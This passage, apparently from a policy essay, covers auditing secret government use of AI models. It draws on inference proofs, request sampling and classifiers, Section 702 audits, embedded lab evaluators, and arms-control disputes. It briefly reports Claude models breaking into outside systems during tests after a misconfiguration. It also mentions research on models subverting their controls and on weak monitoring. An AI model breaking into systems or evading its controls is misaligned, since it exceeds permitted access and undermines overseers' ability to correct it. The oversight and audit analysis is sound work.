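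Both systems also work on whole numbers, so they prove statements about a converted version of the model. Song objects that companies don't serve this version, and that an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof when the two versions choose different tokens. Solberg's solution is to serve the converted model. On one standard text, the converted model's first choice of token matched the original's 86 percent of the time. Two other converted models, however, scored within two points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics exams. An agency would have to decide whether that loss was acceptable for military or intelligence work.

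Song proposes proving random pieces of the original computation instead. With the default settings, a provider could cheat on just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much proving work. The system is at an early stage, and took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

The main difficulty for the agency is that these systems are designed for a customer who knows the request and wants to check a company that keeps its weights secret. Here the developer already has the weights, and the agency needs to keep the requests and responses secret. In principle, a proof could hide the text and show only that it matches a hash in the log, so the developer could check it without clearance. Until someone builds such a system at a reasonable cost, a cleared auditor who re-runs requests is the better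 choice. Song notes that re-running requires the weights, the full text and the seed, which ordinary customers of a secret model never have. An auditor inside the classified network could have all three.

### What the treaty studies offer

Two studies of how countries might verify AI treaties cover many of the same techniques. In one, Scher and Thiergart consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that a data center is not running a large training project, and confirming that a safety test used the real model. The third is closest to what a supply contract would need to verify. They suggest running the test inside secure hardware and checking that the code and weights match those in use, much like the hash and acceptance test above. They caution that testing is immature, so the parties could be sure they had tested the right model and still not know whether it was safe.

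Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, but they think engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centers immediately. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This suits the invented agency well, because a million responses a day at 1.5 seconds each would keep only about 17 chips busy, and an inspector could check every serial number in an hour.

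Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. Each could in theory verify compliance by itself, so if one failed, the others could still work. The last column of the table applies each layer to a contract.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Use in a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they ran | Some features are common; security against states is unsolved | Attestation, mainly to protect the agency |
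| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Needs new analysis methods and possibly new hardware | A second log, if security officials approve the device |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured computing must match declared work, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Unsolved technical problems | Re-running samples |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon; results uncertain | Reports to the inspector general |
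| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; staff may lie successfully | Questioning by cleared auditors |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | States already do this | None for a company |

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody can yet use a recording of all the traffic between a group of chips to show that the chips did only the declared work. Engineers also need reliable ways to check a finished chip against its published design for hidden circuits, and to detect fake data designed to pass a partial re-run.

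These problems are less pressing for a contract than for a treaty. Baker and colleagues considered thousands of chips running for months under a government determined to hide their use, while the invented agency needs only about 17 chips. Its dispute also began with a whistleblower, the former employee of the prime contractor. If the contract had named a cleared official to receive such reports, the whistleblower could have gone to that official first, while the servers still held the model that had answered the requests.

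## Auditing use that must stay secret

Re-running logged requests can establish which model answered them, but someone still has to read the requests and decide whether the contract allowed them. The developer in this hypothetical case is not allowed to read them, and the agency would prefer to find nothing wrong. The two sides therefore have to agree on who reads the requests, what that person may see, and how much the developer learns afterwards.

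### Who audits and what they may report

The agency's own inspector general is the easiest choice of auditor. US inspectors general have cleared staff, a legal right to their agency's records, and a duty to tell Congress about serious problems. But their independence has limits. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Department. The Secretary can also block the Department's inspector general from carrying out an audit on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

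A private firm with security-cleared staff depends less on the agency's leaders but more on whoever pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The agency and the developer could split the fee and appoint the firm for a fixed term of, say, four years.

The developer's cleared staff know how the model fails and might recognize a request worded to get around the model's training. But they work for one side of the dispute, and the government can withdraw their clearances. They also can't share secrets with colleagues who lack clearance, so an engineer who knows about a breach might be unable to tell the company's chief executive. A team with members from both sides would be harder for either side to dismiss. The contract would have to let the team's members report separately, or one of them could block every finding.

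The invented agency's inspector general should probably do the routine reading, and an outside firm should repeat part of it each year. The developer's cleared staff could explain how the model works without choosing what the auditors read.

Auditors seldom need to see everything at once. As with managed access at a weapons site, they can start with metadata and each project's written authorization, then read the text of selected requests, and ask for users' names only if a request looks prohibited. They should choose the requests after the agency has released that night's tree head, so that nobody can alter the entries before the auditors read them.

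The report that leaves the classified network could follow a fixed form. A monthly report might read: "We read 30,000 requests chosen at random and 32,000 that the classifier flagged. We found two breaches of the surveillance clause, in one project. The agency refused us access to one other project." The developer would learn whether the agency had kept its promise but almost nothing about its intelligence work.

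Security officers need some power to redact this report, since even a project's title could reveal a secret. The contract can limit redactions to an agreed list of subjects and forbid redacting a few facts: the clause, the number of breaches, and any refusal to give the auditors access. Auditors should also have the right to tell the developer that the agency removed something and whether the removal affected their conclusions, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether an audit that looks clean was censored.

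### How many requests to read

Suppose that 100 of the agency's 1,000,000 requests on one day are prohibited, and the auditor reads a random selection. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the chance of missing all 100 has to be 5 percent:

(1 − share read)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The auditor has to read 2.95 percent of the requests, or about 29,500. At 30 seconds each, that would take 31 people a full working day. If only one request is prohibited, the auditor has to read 950,000 for the same chance of finding it, which would take nearly a thousand people a day.

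These figures assume that a reader recognizes every prohibited request. A reader who recognized only half would have to read about 59,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 100. The chance of catching any particular prohibited request would never exceed 50 percent.

Reading a random sample of requests is much more practical for catching repeated violations than isolated ones. If an office sends 100 prohibited requests every day, one person reading 1,000 random requests a day has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a prohibited one on the first day, but about a 95 percent chance within 30 days.

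A classifier can select requests for review better than random sampling can. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the 100 prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,900. It would flag 90 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so about 8 percent of the flagged requests would be prohibited. One person could read all 1,090 in about nine hours, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain no prohibited requests.

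If there were only one prohibited request, the classifier would still have a 90 percent chance of flagging it, but it would be among about 1,000 false alarms, and a bored reader could easily miss it. The auditor can test for this by adding a few invented violations to the flagged requests, much as chemical weapons inspectors send control samples to their laboratories.

The 90 percent figure is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it comes from test examples and a user who knows roughly what the classifier looks for can phrase a request differently. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten requests the classifier missed, the auditor would have to read about 259,000 unflagged requests. A smaller random sample can at least show whether the classifier is failing badly. If the auditor reads 1,000 unflagged requests a day for 30 days and finds nothing,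 the classifier is probably missing fewer than about 100 a day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search on a larger scale. During security tests, Claude models had broken into outside systems because a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, and widened the search to about 481 million. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious.

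At 30 seconds each, people would have needed nearly 40 working years to read the flagged transcripts, so a search this large needs a model as the second reader. The first search had failed because it left out some transcripts, which a better classifier would not have fixed. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so preparing material for an outsider can expose gaps before the outsider reads anything.

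A specific complaint saves more work than a classifier. Suppose the former employee names an office that sends 5,000 requests a day, and all 100 prohibited requests came from there. The auditor needs to read only about 150 of the office's requests to have a 95 percent chance of finding a prohibited one, which takes a little over an hour. Reading all 5,000 would take one person about a week. But an auditor can't rely on complaints alone, because if everyone in an office approves of a prohibited project, there may never be a complaint.

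Auditors often can't detect a breach of a surveillance clause by checking single requests. No single request breaks the invented contract's limit of 200 residents in 30 days, so the auditor also has to sample whole projects and count the names in each. If 4 of 400 long-running projects exceed the limit, an auditor who examines 40 random projects a month has about a one in three chance of picking at least one of the four in the first month, and a 99 percent chance within a year.

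The best arrangement for the agency is probably to run the classifier every day, because it is the only affordable way to catch a rare violation. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen requests a day would check the classifier and catch patterns of use that it misses. After a credible complaint, the auditor should read everything from the office concerned.

### Audits of Section 702 searches

The closest precedent for auditing secret government use comes from surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collected messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners. FBI staff could search the collection for a particular American if the search was reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Much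 like the invented agency's analysts, they typed names into a secret system, and outsiders could not see whether they followed the rules.

In 2018 Congress required agencies to record each search term that referred to an American. The FBI resisted separating these searches from the rest, but it lost in court in 2019 and agreed to make staff write a reason before they opened the results. Its software offered some ready-made reasons, which staff could click through just as they could a list of projects. The FBI removed them in 2021, so staff had to explain each search in their own words.

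Justice Department lawyers visited FBI field offices, read samples of the searches and the reasons recorded for them, and questioned staff about doubtful ones. They reported violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges supervise the program in secret.

The reviews uncovered serious misuse. In one case, someone at the FBI searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the names had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. Staff also searched for 133 people arrested around the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. A surveillance court opinion that the government released in May 2023 mentioned more than 278,000 improper searches over several years.

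Some of the most effective remedies were changes to the software. Until 2021, an FBI search could include the Section 702 data by default, so staff sometimes searched it without meaning to. The FBI then required staff to opt in to searching the data, and to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms. Its internal auditors found that about 18 percent of sampled searches broke the rules before these changes and about 4 percent afterwards. Later Justice Department reviews put the figure at under 2 percent.

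The number of searches fell even faster. The FBI made about 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, then 119,383, 57,094 and 5,518 in the three years that followed. One hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the first year's searches, so ordinary searches fell less sharply than the total. Even a 2 percent error rate across 57,094 searches would mean more than 1,100 violations.

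In April 2024 Congress went further, requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for an American in advance and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days. Auditing every search is feasible because 5,518 a year is only about 15 a day. The invented agency can't have people read a million requests a day, but it could require approval and a written reason whenever a request involves residents' names, and have the inspector general read all of those requests.

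This works only if the system recognizes which searches the rules cover. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that a filtering tool had let FBI staff pull up particular people's messages without the FBI treating this as a search, so those searches had bypassed both the approvals and the audits. At the agency, a rule written for typed names might not apply when an analyst uploads a spreadsheet of residents and asks the model to "sort this".

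The precedent would only partly reassure a developer. The auditors worked for the government, as did the people they audited, and the public didn't learn about searches from 2020 until 2023. A supplier that relied on published reports would have kept serving the agency until then. The contract should entitle the developer to the auditor's short report within, say, 60 days.

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 only until April 2026. Its transition rules let surveillance continue under any yearly approval the court had already granted, even if Congress did not renew the section again. A contract that borrows these audit rules should state them in full, because a reference to the statute could lose its meaning when Congress changes the law or lets it expire.

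### OpenAI's claim that it can verify use

OpenAI checks the use of its classified deployment itself, with its own classifiers and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company says it will be able to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's main argument is that a usage policy alone is a weak safeguard, and that other developers have relied on one after reducing their technical protections. This fairly describes Claude's position on classified networks. OpenAI also keeps its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone. This limit is easier to verify than the others because an auditor can check where a model runs without reading any prompts. It rules out a drone that carries its own copy of the model, but a cloud model could still send instructions to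 a weapon over a data link. For that case, OpenAI has to rely on its contract and filters.

In an internal message dated February 27, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Department had said about it "just straight up lies". The government cited the message against Anthropic, and the Northern District of California quotes it. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won the Department's business, hours after his own company lost it. OpenAI published its terms the next day and strengthened them on March 2, so his remarks are poor evidence about the final arrangement.

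The classifier arithmetic gives a better reason for doubt. If OpenAI's classifiers performed like the hypothetical classifier, 92 percent of their flags would be false alarms, and someone would have to read the flagged prompts to find the real violations. If only the Department's staff can read them, the verification is not independent. Even if OpenAI's cleared researchers can read the prompts, they may need the Department's records to learn whether a list of names includes Americans or whether an analyst had a warrant.

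OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its staff can read prompts, who receives the flags, or whether cleared researchers may tell the company's executives about a breach. Being "in the loop" could mean reading flagged requests every morning or attending a monthly meeting. The company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but its executives could hardly use that right if the people who knew about a breach were forbidden to tell them.

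OpenAI probably has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic did, since it at least operates a filter. It also has more power over a running system, which is what the Department said it feared from Anthropic. But until OpenAI or the Department discloses who reads the flagged requests, outsiders cannot check whether the aim to "independently verify" is being met.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

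AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators into their offices to study their models and safety practices. The published terms of these arrangements give the evaluators no role in checking how government customers use a model. The terms are still useful here because the evaluators, like auditors of secret use, must publish conclusions that rest on confidential evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

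EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators.

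A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published enough detail to compare with Anthropic's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

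| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can remove | Material in preset categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
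| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally | Staff remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

All three can say publicly when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The invented agency's auditor should have both rights, with a judge who has security clearance in place of the committee.

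The rule on staff remarks is more awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing a misheard corridor comment, which is a reasonable worry after the argument over an Anthropic executive's remark about Venezuela. But an employee who reveals a real problem may be the only source for it, and the company then controls whether the public hears about it.

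In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive" than the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of organizations. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and which OpenAI reportedly considered buying. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

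METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a reader can lose when evidence stays secret. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The three researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that gave the company a veto. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and methods.

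The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led the researchers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. To its credit, Anthropic let METR say this and made no redactions to the review.

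The next assessment drew on far more confidential evidence, and Anthropic let METR publish less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep useful information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

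METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company with a veto over the review might have been tempted to block that finding.

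For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR sent the companies private reports and published a joint one, and the companies approved which of their secrets the joint report could include. A government could do the same for audits of its own use, with a full report for cleared officials and a short one for suppliers. It would have to let the auditor say when the short version leaves out something important, a condition METR obtained from Anthropic.

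## Settling a dispute over the facts

An audit may not end the dispute. The hypothetical agency can reject the auditor's finding, and the developer can still believe the former employee's story about bulk searches even if the auditor could not confirm it. The contract should state in advance what each side has to do next and by when, because after an accusation each side will favor the procedure that suits its case.

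### From written notice to court

The two sides could follow the five steps below. US law sets the deadlines in the last row, and the others are suggestions.

| Step | Time limit | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of the alleged fact | 10 days after a party learns of it | Nothing changes |
| Preservation of records | Deletion stops the same day; written confirmation within 3 days | Continues, with logging on |
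| Joint technical inquiry | 30 days | Continues, except that the disputed project pauses or gets closer review |
| Decision by a named neutral | 30 days | Same as during the inquiry |
| Contracting officer, then a board or court | Usually 60 days for the officer to decide or set a date; then 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue | The supplier keeps performing |

The notice should allege something a third party could check, such as "in May this office used the model to profile more than 200 residents without a court order". It should cite the clause and list the records that would confirm or refute the claim. Michael's memorandum of March 2 would not meet this standard because it gave no date, speaker or document for Anthropic's supposed demand.

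The contract could discourage careless accusations by borrowing the certification requirement from the standard US disputes clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.233-1 Disputes* (2014). That clause requires a supplier claiming more than $100,000 to certify that it is acting in good faith and that its supporting data are "accurate and complete" as far as it knows. Any classified details should go only to the agency's cleared official.

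The agency must preserve the log, the project's authorization and any court orders, and the developer must preserve the weights it delivered and its messages with the former employee. The prime contractor and the cloud host should also get the preservation notice, or they may delete their billing counts as part of routine cleanup.

For the joint inquiry, each side names two cleared specialists. They check the log against the tree heads, then count requests, names and court orders. They write one document listing the facts they agree on and, for each fact still in dispute, the record or test that would settle it. The dispute might end here, for example if the requests turn out to be a software test with made-up names.

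The neutral decides only the questions that the specialists could not resolve. The parties should name this person and a substitute when they sign the contract, because a new Top Secret clearance can take many months. A retired judge with a technical adviser would be a sensible choice.

Before a US court can hear the case, the developer has to submit its claim to the contracting officer, the agency employee in charge of the contract. The officer works for one of the parties, but a court or board of contract appeals later considers the facts afresh. The developer should attach the neutral third party's finding to its claim. That finding will probably be advisory, because US agencies may accept binding arbitration only under their own guidelines.

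When a developer supplies its model through a prime contractor, only the prime contractor can bring a claim against the government, and it may not want to annoy its customer. The developer's agreement with the prime contractor should therefore require the contractor to pass the developer's claims on to the government.

The same steps work when the agency accuses the developer, for example of hiding a change in an update. The agency would keep running the old version and postpone the update until the specialists had compared the two.

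### Keeping the service running

Under the standard US clause, a supplier must "proceed diligently with performance" while a dispute is pending and comply with the contracting officer's decisions. Refusing to follow the officer's directions generally counts as abandoning or repudiating the contract, according to *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, a guide by the law firm Cohen Seglias. A developer that cut off its service after an accusation would therefore risk breaching the contract itself, even if the accusation later proved true.

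The basic clause imposes this duty to keep performing only during disputes "arising under" the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* defines these as claims for relief that another clause of the contract provides. If the usage policy lets the developer demand that the agency suspend a project, a claim for suspension arises under the contract. If the policy provides no remedy, the claim may only "relate to" the contract, and the supplier's duty to continue is less certain.

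Agencies can remove this doubt with alternate wording that extends the duty to keep performing to both kinds of claim. NASA's rule, *1833.215 Contract clause*, requires its officers to use that wording whenever continued performance is vital to national security. A developer supplying a classified network should expect it in the contract.

Under the Claude pattern, the developer cannot stop a deployed model, so the duty mainly concerns support staff and replacement models. The duty matters more under OpenAI's arrangement, because a company that runs the filters could block the disputed requests. The contracting officer could decide that the contract allows the requests and order the company to let them through while it appeals. The company might then have to spend a year or more supporting the surveillance it had complained about, and a court would probably award only money at the end.

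A contract can make this easier to accept by providing for a narrow pause. During the inquiry, the agency would either suspend the disputed project or have the inspector general approve each of its requests in advance. If the project sends 5,000 of the agency's 1 million daily requests, approving them would take about five full-time staff, and the other 995,000 would continue as usual. Since the pause is a term of the contract, the supplier would be complying with the contract by observing it.

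### The Standing Consultative Commission

Under arms control treaties, rival powers usually raise complaints with each other in a standing commission rather than before a judge. The United States and the Soviet Union created the best-known one, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), in December 1972. It dealt with the ABM Treaty, a companion agreement on offensive missiles, and an earlier agreement on avoiding accidental nuclear war.

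The founding document, the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), required at least two sessions a year, and more if either side asked. Each country appointed a commissioner, and the two took turns presiding. Neither could outvote the other, and no outsider could break a tie. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*, the commissioners could exchange messages between sessions and set up working groups. They met in private and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed.

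The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains testimony from two American commissioners and a State Department history of the complaints. Graybeal, the ABM Treaty negotiator and the earlier of the two commissioners, argued that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. He also wanted each side to raise a question as soon as it had its facts straight, because delay would add to suspicion.

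An admission sometimes settled the facts. In early 1976 the Soviets acknowledged, before the Americans could raise the matter, that they had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They promised to finish by June 1 and not to begin sea trials of any more submarines carrying the replacements until then, and they kept both promises.

In other cases, the accused country changed what it was doing without admitting fault. From 1973, American crews working on missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, and the Soviets complained that these hid the silos from satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out bad weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. The Soviets denied testing an air defense radar against ballistic missiles, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it.

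The commissioners testified while the Senate was considering another arms treaty, so they had reason to present the SCC's record favorably. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, was much less impressed. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. "The problem is violations." He thought the previous administration had settled its complaints by accepting what the Soviets had done.

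Perle had a reasonable objection about deliberate violations, but the Standing Consultative Commission was an inexpensive way to deal with the rest. The agency and the developer could copy it by each naming one person with a security clearance and having the two meet privately every month. The developer could then ask about a sudden rise in requests without accusing anyone. Anthropic had no such channel when its executive's question about Venezuela reached the Department second-hand.

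### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country, facing outward. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts to explain why the Soviet Union built its radar near Krasnoyarsk. Sites that the ABM Treaty allowed, such as Noril'sk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for the builders. The defense minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site, and they could publicly explain the radar as a space-tracking station.

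The Soviets kept to that story for years. On December 18, 1986, a British minister told Parliament that the United States had received no satisfactory answer to its questions (Hansard, 1986). Six days later Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because of the direction it faced. George Washington University later published the note.

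The Soviets did not quickly admit the violation, even as the evidence improved. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a satellite photograph of the site from a commercial Swedish company. That September the Soviets let three American congressmen and their advisers visit and take about 1,000 photographs. The visitors announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They found an unfinished, shoddily built station with no protection against a nuclear blast, and they doubted that it could ever direct a missile defense.

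The State Department still called the radar a violation, and it was one, because even an early-warning radar was illegal in that location. But the visitors had good reason to doubt officials' accusation that the Soviets had built it to direct a missile defense. If someone had asked a neutral party only where the radar was and which way it faced, its purpose would have mattered much less.

By August 1988 the United States was saying that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets leveled the radar station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets stopped construction that October and offered to turn the station into a space research center. In September 1989 President Mikhail Gorbachev promised to take it down without conditions. The following month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that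 the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, and that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out. Crews began dismantling the station in May 1990.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2013 the United States began to complain to Russia about a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

It was harder to show that the missile was illegal than to show where a radar stood. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at ranges beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 at ranges well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then at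 shorter ranges from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, so an outsider had to know that both used the same missile to see the violation.

The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but published very little. Russia would not acknowledge the missile until the United States released its name, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said that the missile had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

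The treaty had its own commission, modeled on the SCC. It met about the missile in November 2016, its first meeting in 13 years, and again in December 2017, but made no progress. The White House (2019) counted more than 30 meetings over nearly six years.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the range limit, if the United States would show that its missile defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, to journalists and foreign military officers, on January 23. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, write that it was unclear whether the canister held a missile. According to Defense Daily,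 the American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, compared the display to judging how far a car can go by looking at it.

She was right about the display, and even a demonstration flight would have proved little if Russia had chosen how much fuel to load. But by staying away, the Americans gave up a chance to measure the canister and ask questions. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, when the United States withdrew.

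Much better public evidence appeared six years later. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official says Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a military source says one flew more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to accuse it, but Reuters also reviewed pictures of debris marked "9M729", and an American missile expert found the parts consistent with what he expected. If the distance is correct, Russia's claim of a 480 km range looks false, unless Russia had greatly extended the range since 2019.

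The quality of the evidence explains part of the difference between the two cases. Anyone could look at a photograph of the radar, and prominent American supporters of arms control publicly called it a violation. With the 9M729, the public had to trust American intelligence, which helped Russia claim there was no proof.

The will to keep an agreement seems to have mattered more than evidence of a violation. Katayev recognized that the radar was a violation almost three years before Shevardnadze admitted it, and Jane's published the photograph more than two years before the admission. The Soviets gave way after the United States made the radar an obstacle to a strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted. Krepon suggests, in what he calls speculation, that Russian generals built the 9M729 to recover what Gorbachev had given up in the INF Treaty. The American government was not determined to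 save that treaty either. It was worried about China, which the treaty did not bind, and President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, a month before his intelligence chief publicly explained the test evidence.

An agency and a developer should therefore define a breach by acts that leave a record, such as profiling 201 people, rather than by what a system could do. They should also tie something both want to the outcome. For example, they could make renewal of the contract depend on both sides completing the inquiry. Withholding the next model instead would revive the Department's fear of a supplier's veto.

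### Dispute boards and expert determination

Large construction projects often use a dispute board, whose members, unlike the SCC's, belong to neither side. Typically the owner and the builder each choose one member before work starts, and those two choose the third. The board reads progress reports and visits the site regularly, so it already knows the project when a dispute begins.

Some boards only make recommendations, while others can issue decisions that bind the parties for the time being. Under the 2017 contracts published by FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, the board has 84 days to decide, and both parties must comply promptly. Either party can object within 28 days and take the dispute to arbitration, but if neither objects, the decision becomes final.

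The reported success rates are extremely high, but many of them come from the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards. The foundation counted 117 Australian projects, worth more than A$73 billion, that had used a board by March 2024, and reported that the process had resolved every dispute so far. For 2000, it reported that 97 percent of disputes on projects with boards had settled without litigation. *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025), a history of research on the subject, is also by a lawyer who was then the foundation's president.

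The most useful independent source is the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* from King's College London (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, 213 respondents gave information on 4,019 boards over six years, and the survey found that the cost of boards appeared "justified by their effectiveness". People who work with boards are probably more likely to answer such a survey. Many commercial disputes settle without a trial anyway, so a rate of 97 percent does not show how many lawsuits the boards prevented.

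Construction disputes are usually about delays and extra costs, according to the survey. The parties can often compromise on those, but they could not easily compromise on whether an office spied on residents. Still, a board of three members with security clearances who visited the agency every quarter would understand its log and projects far better than a judge who first heard of them two years later.

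Expert determination is cheaper for a single technical question. The parties appoint one expert, state the question in writing and agree to accept the answer, much as the buyer and seller of a company may let an accountant settle the final price. The expert investigates instead of holding a trial. English courts seldom reopen the answer unless the expert was dishonest or answered a different question.

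Referring the dispute to an expert would suit questions such as whether the weights on a server match the signed hash, or how many entries are missing from the log. It would be less suitable for deciding whether a particular use was mass surveillance, because the expert would have to interpret the contract as well as examine the evidence.

### Lost and withheld records

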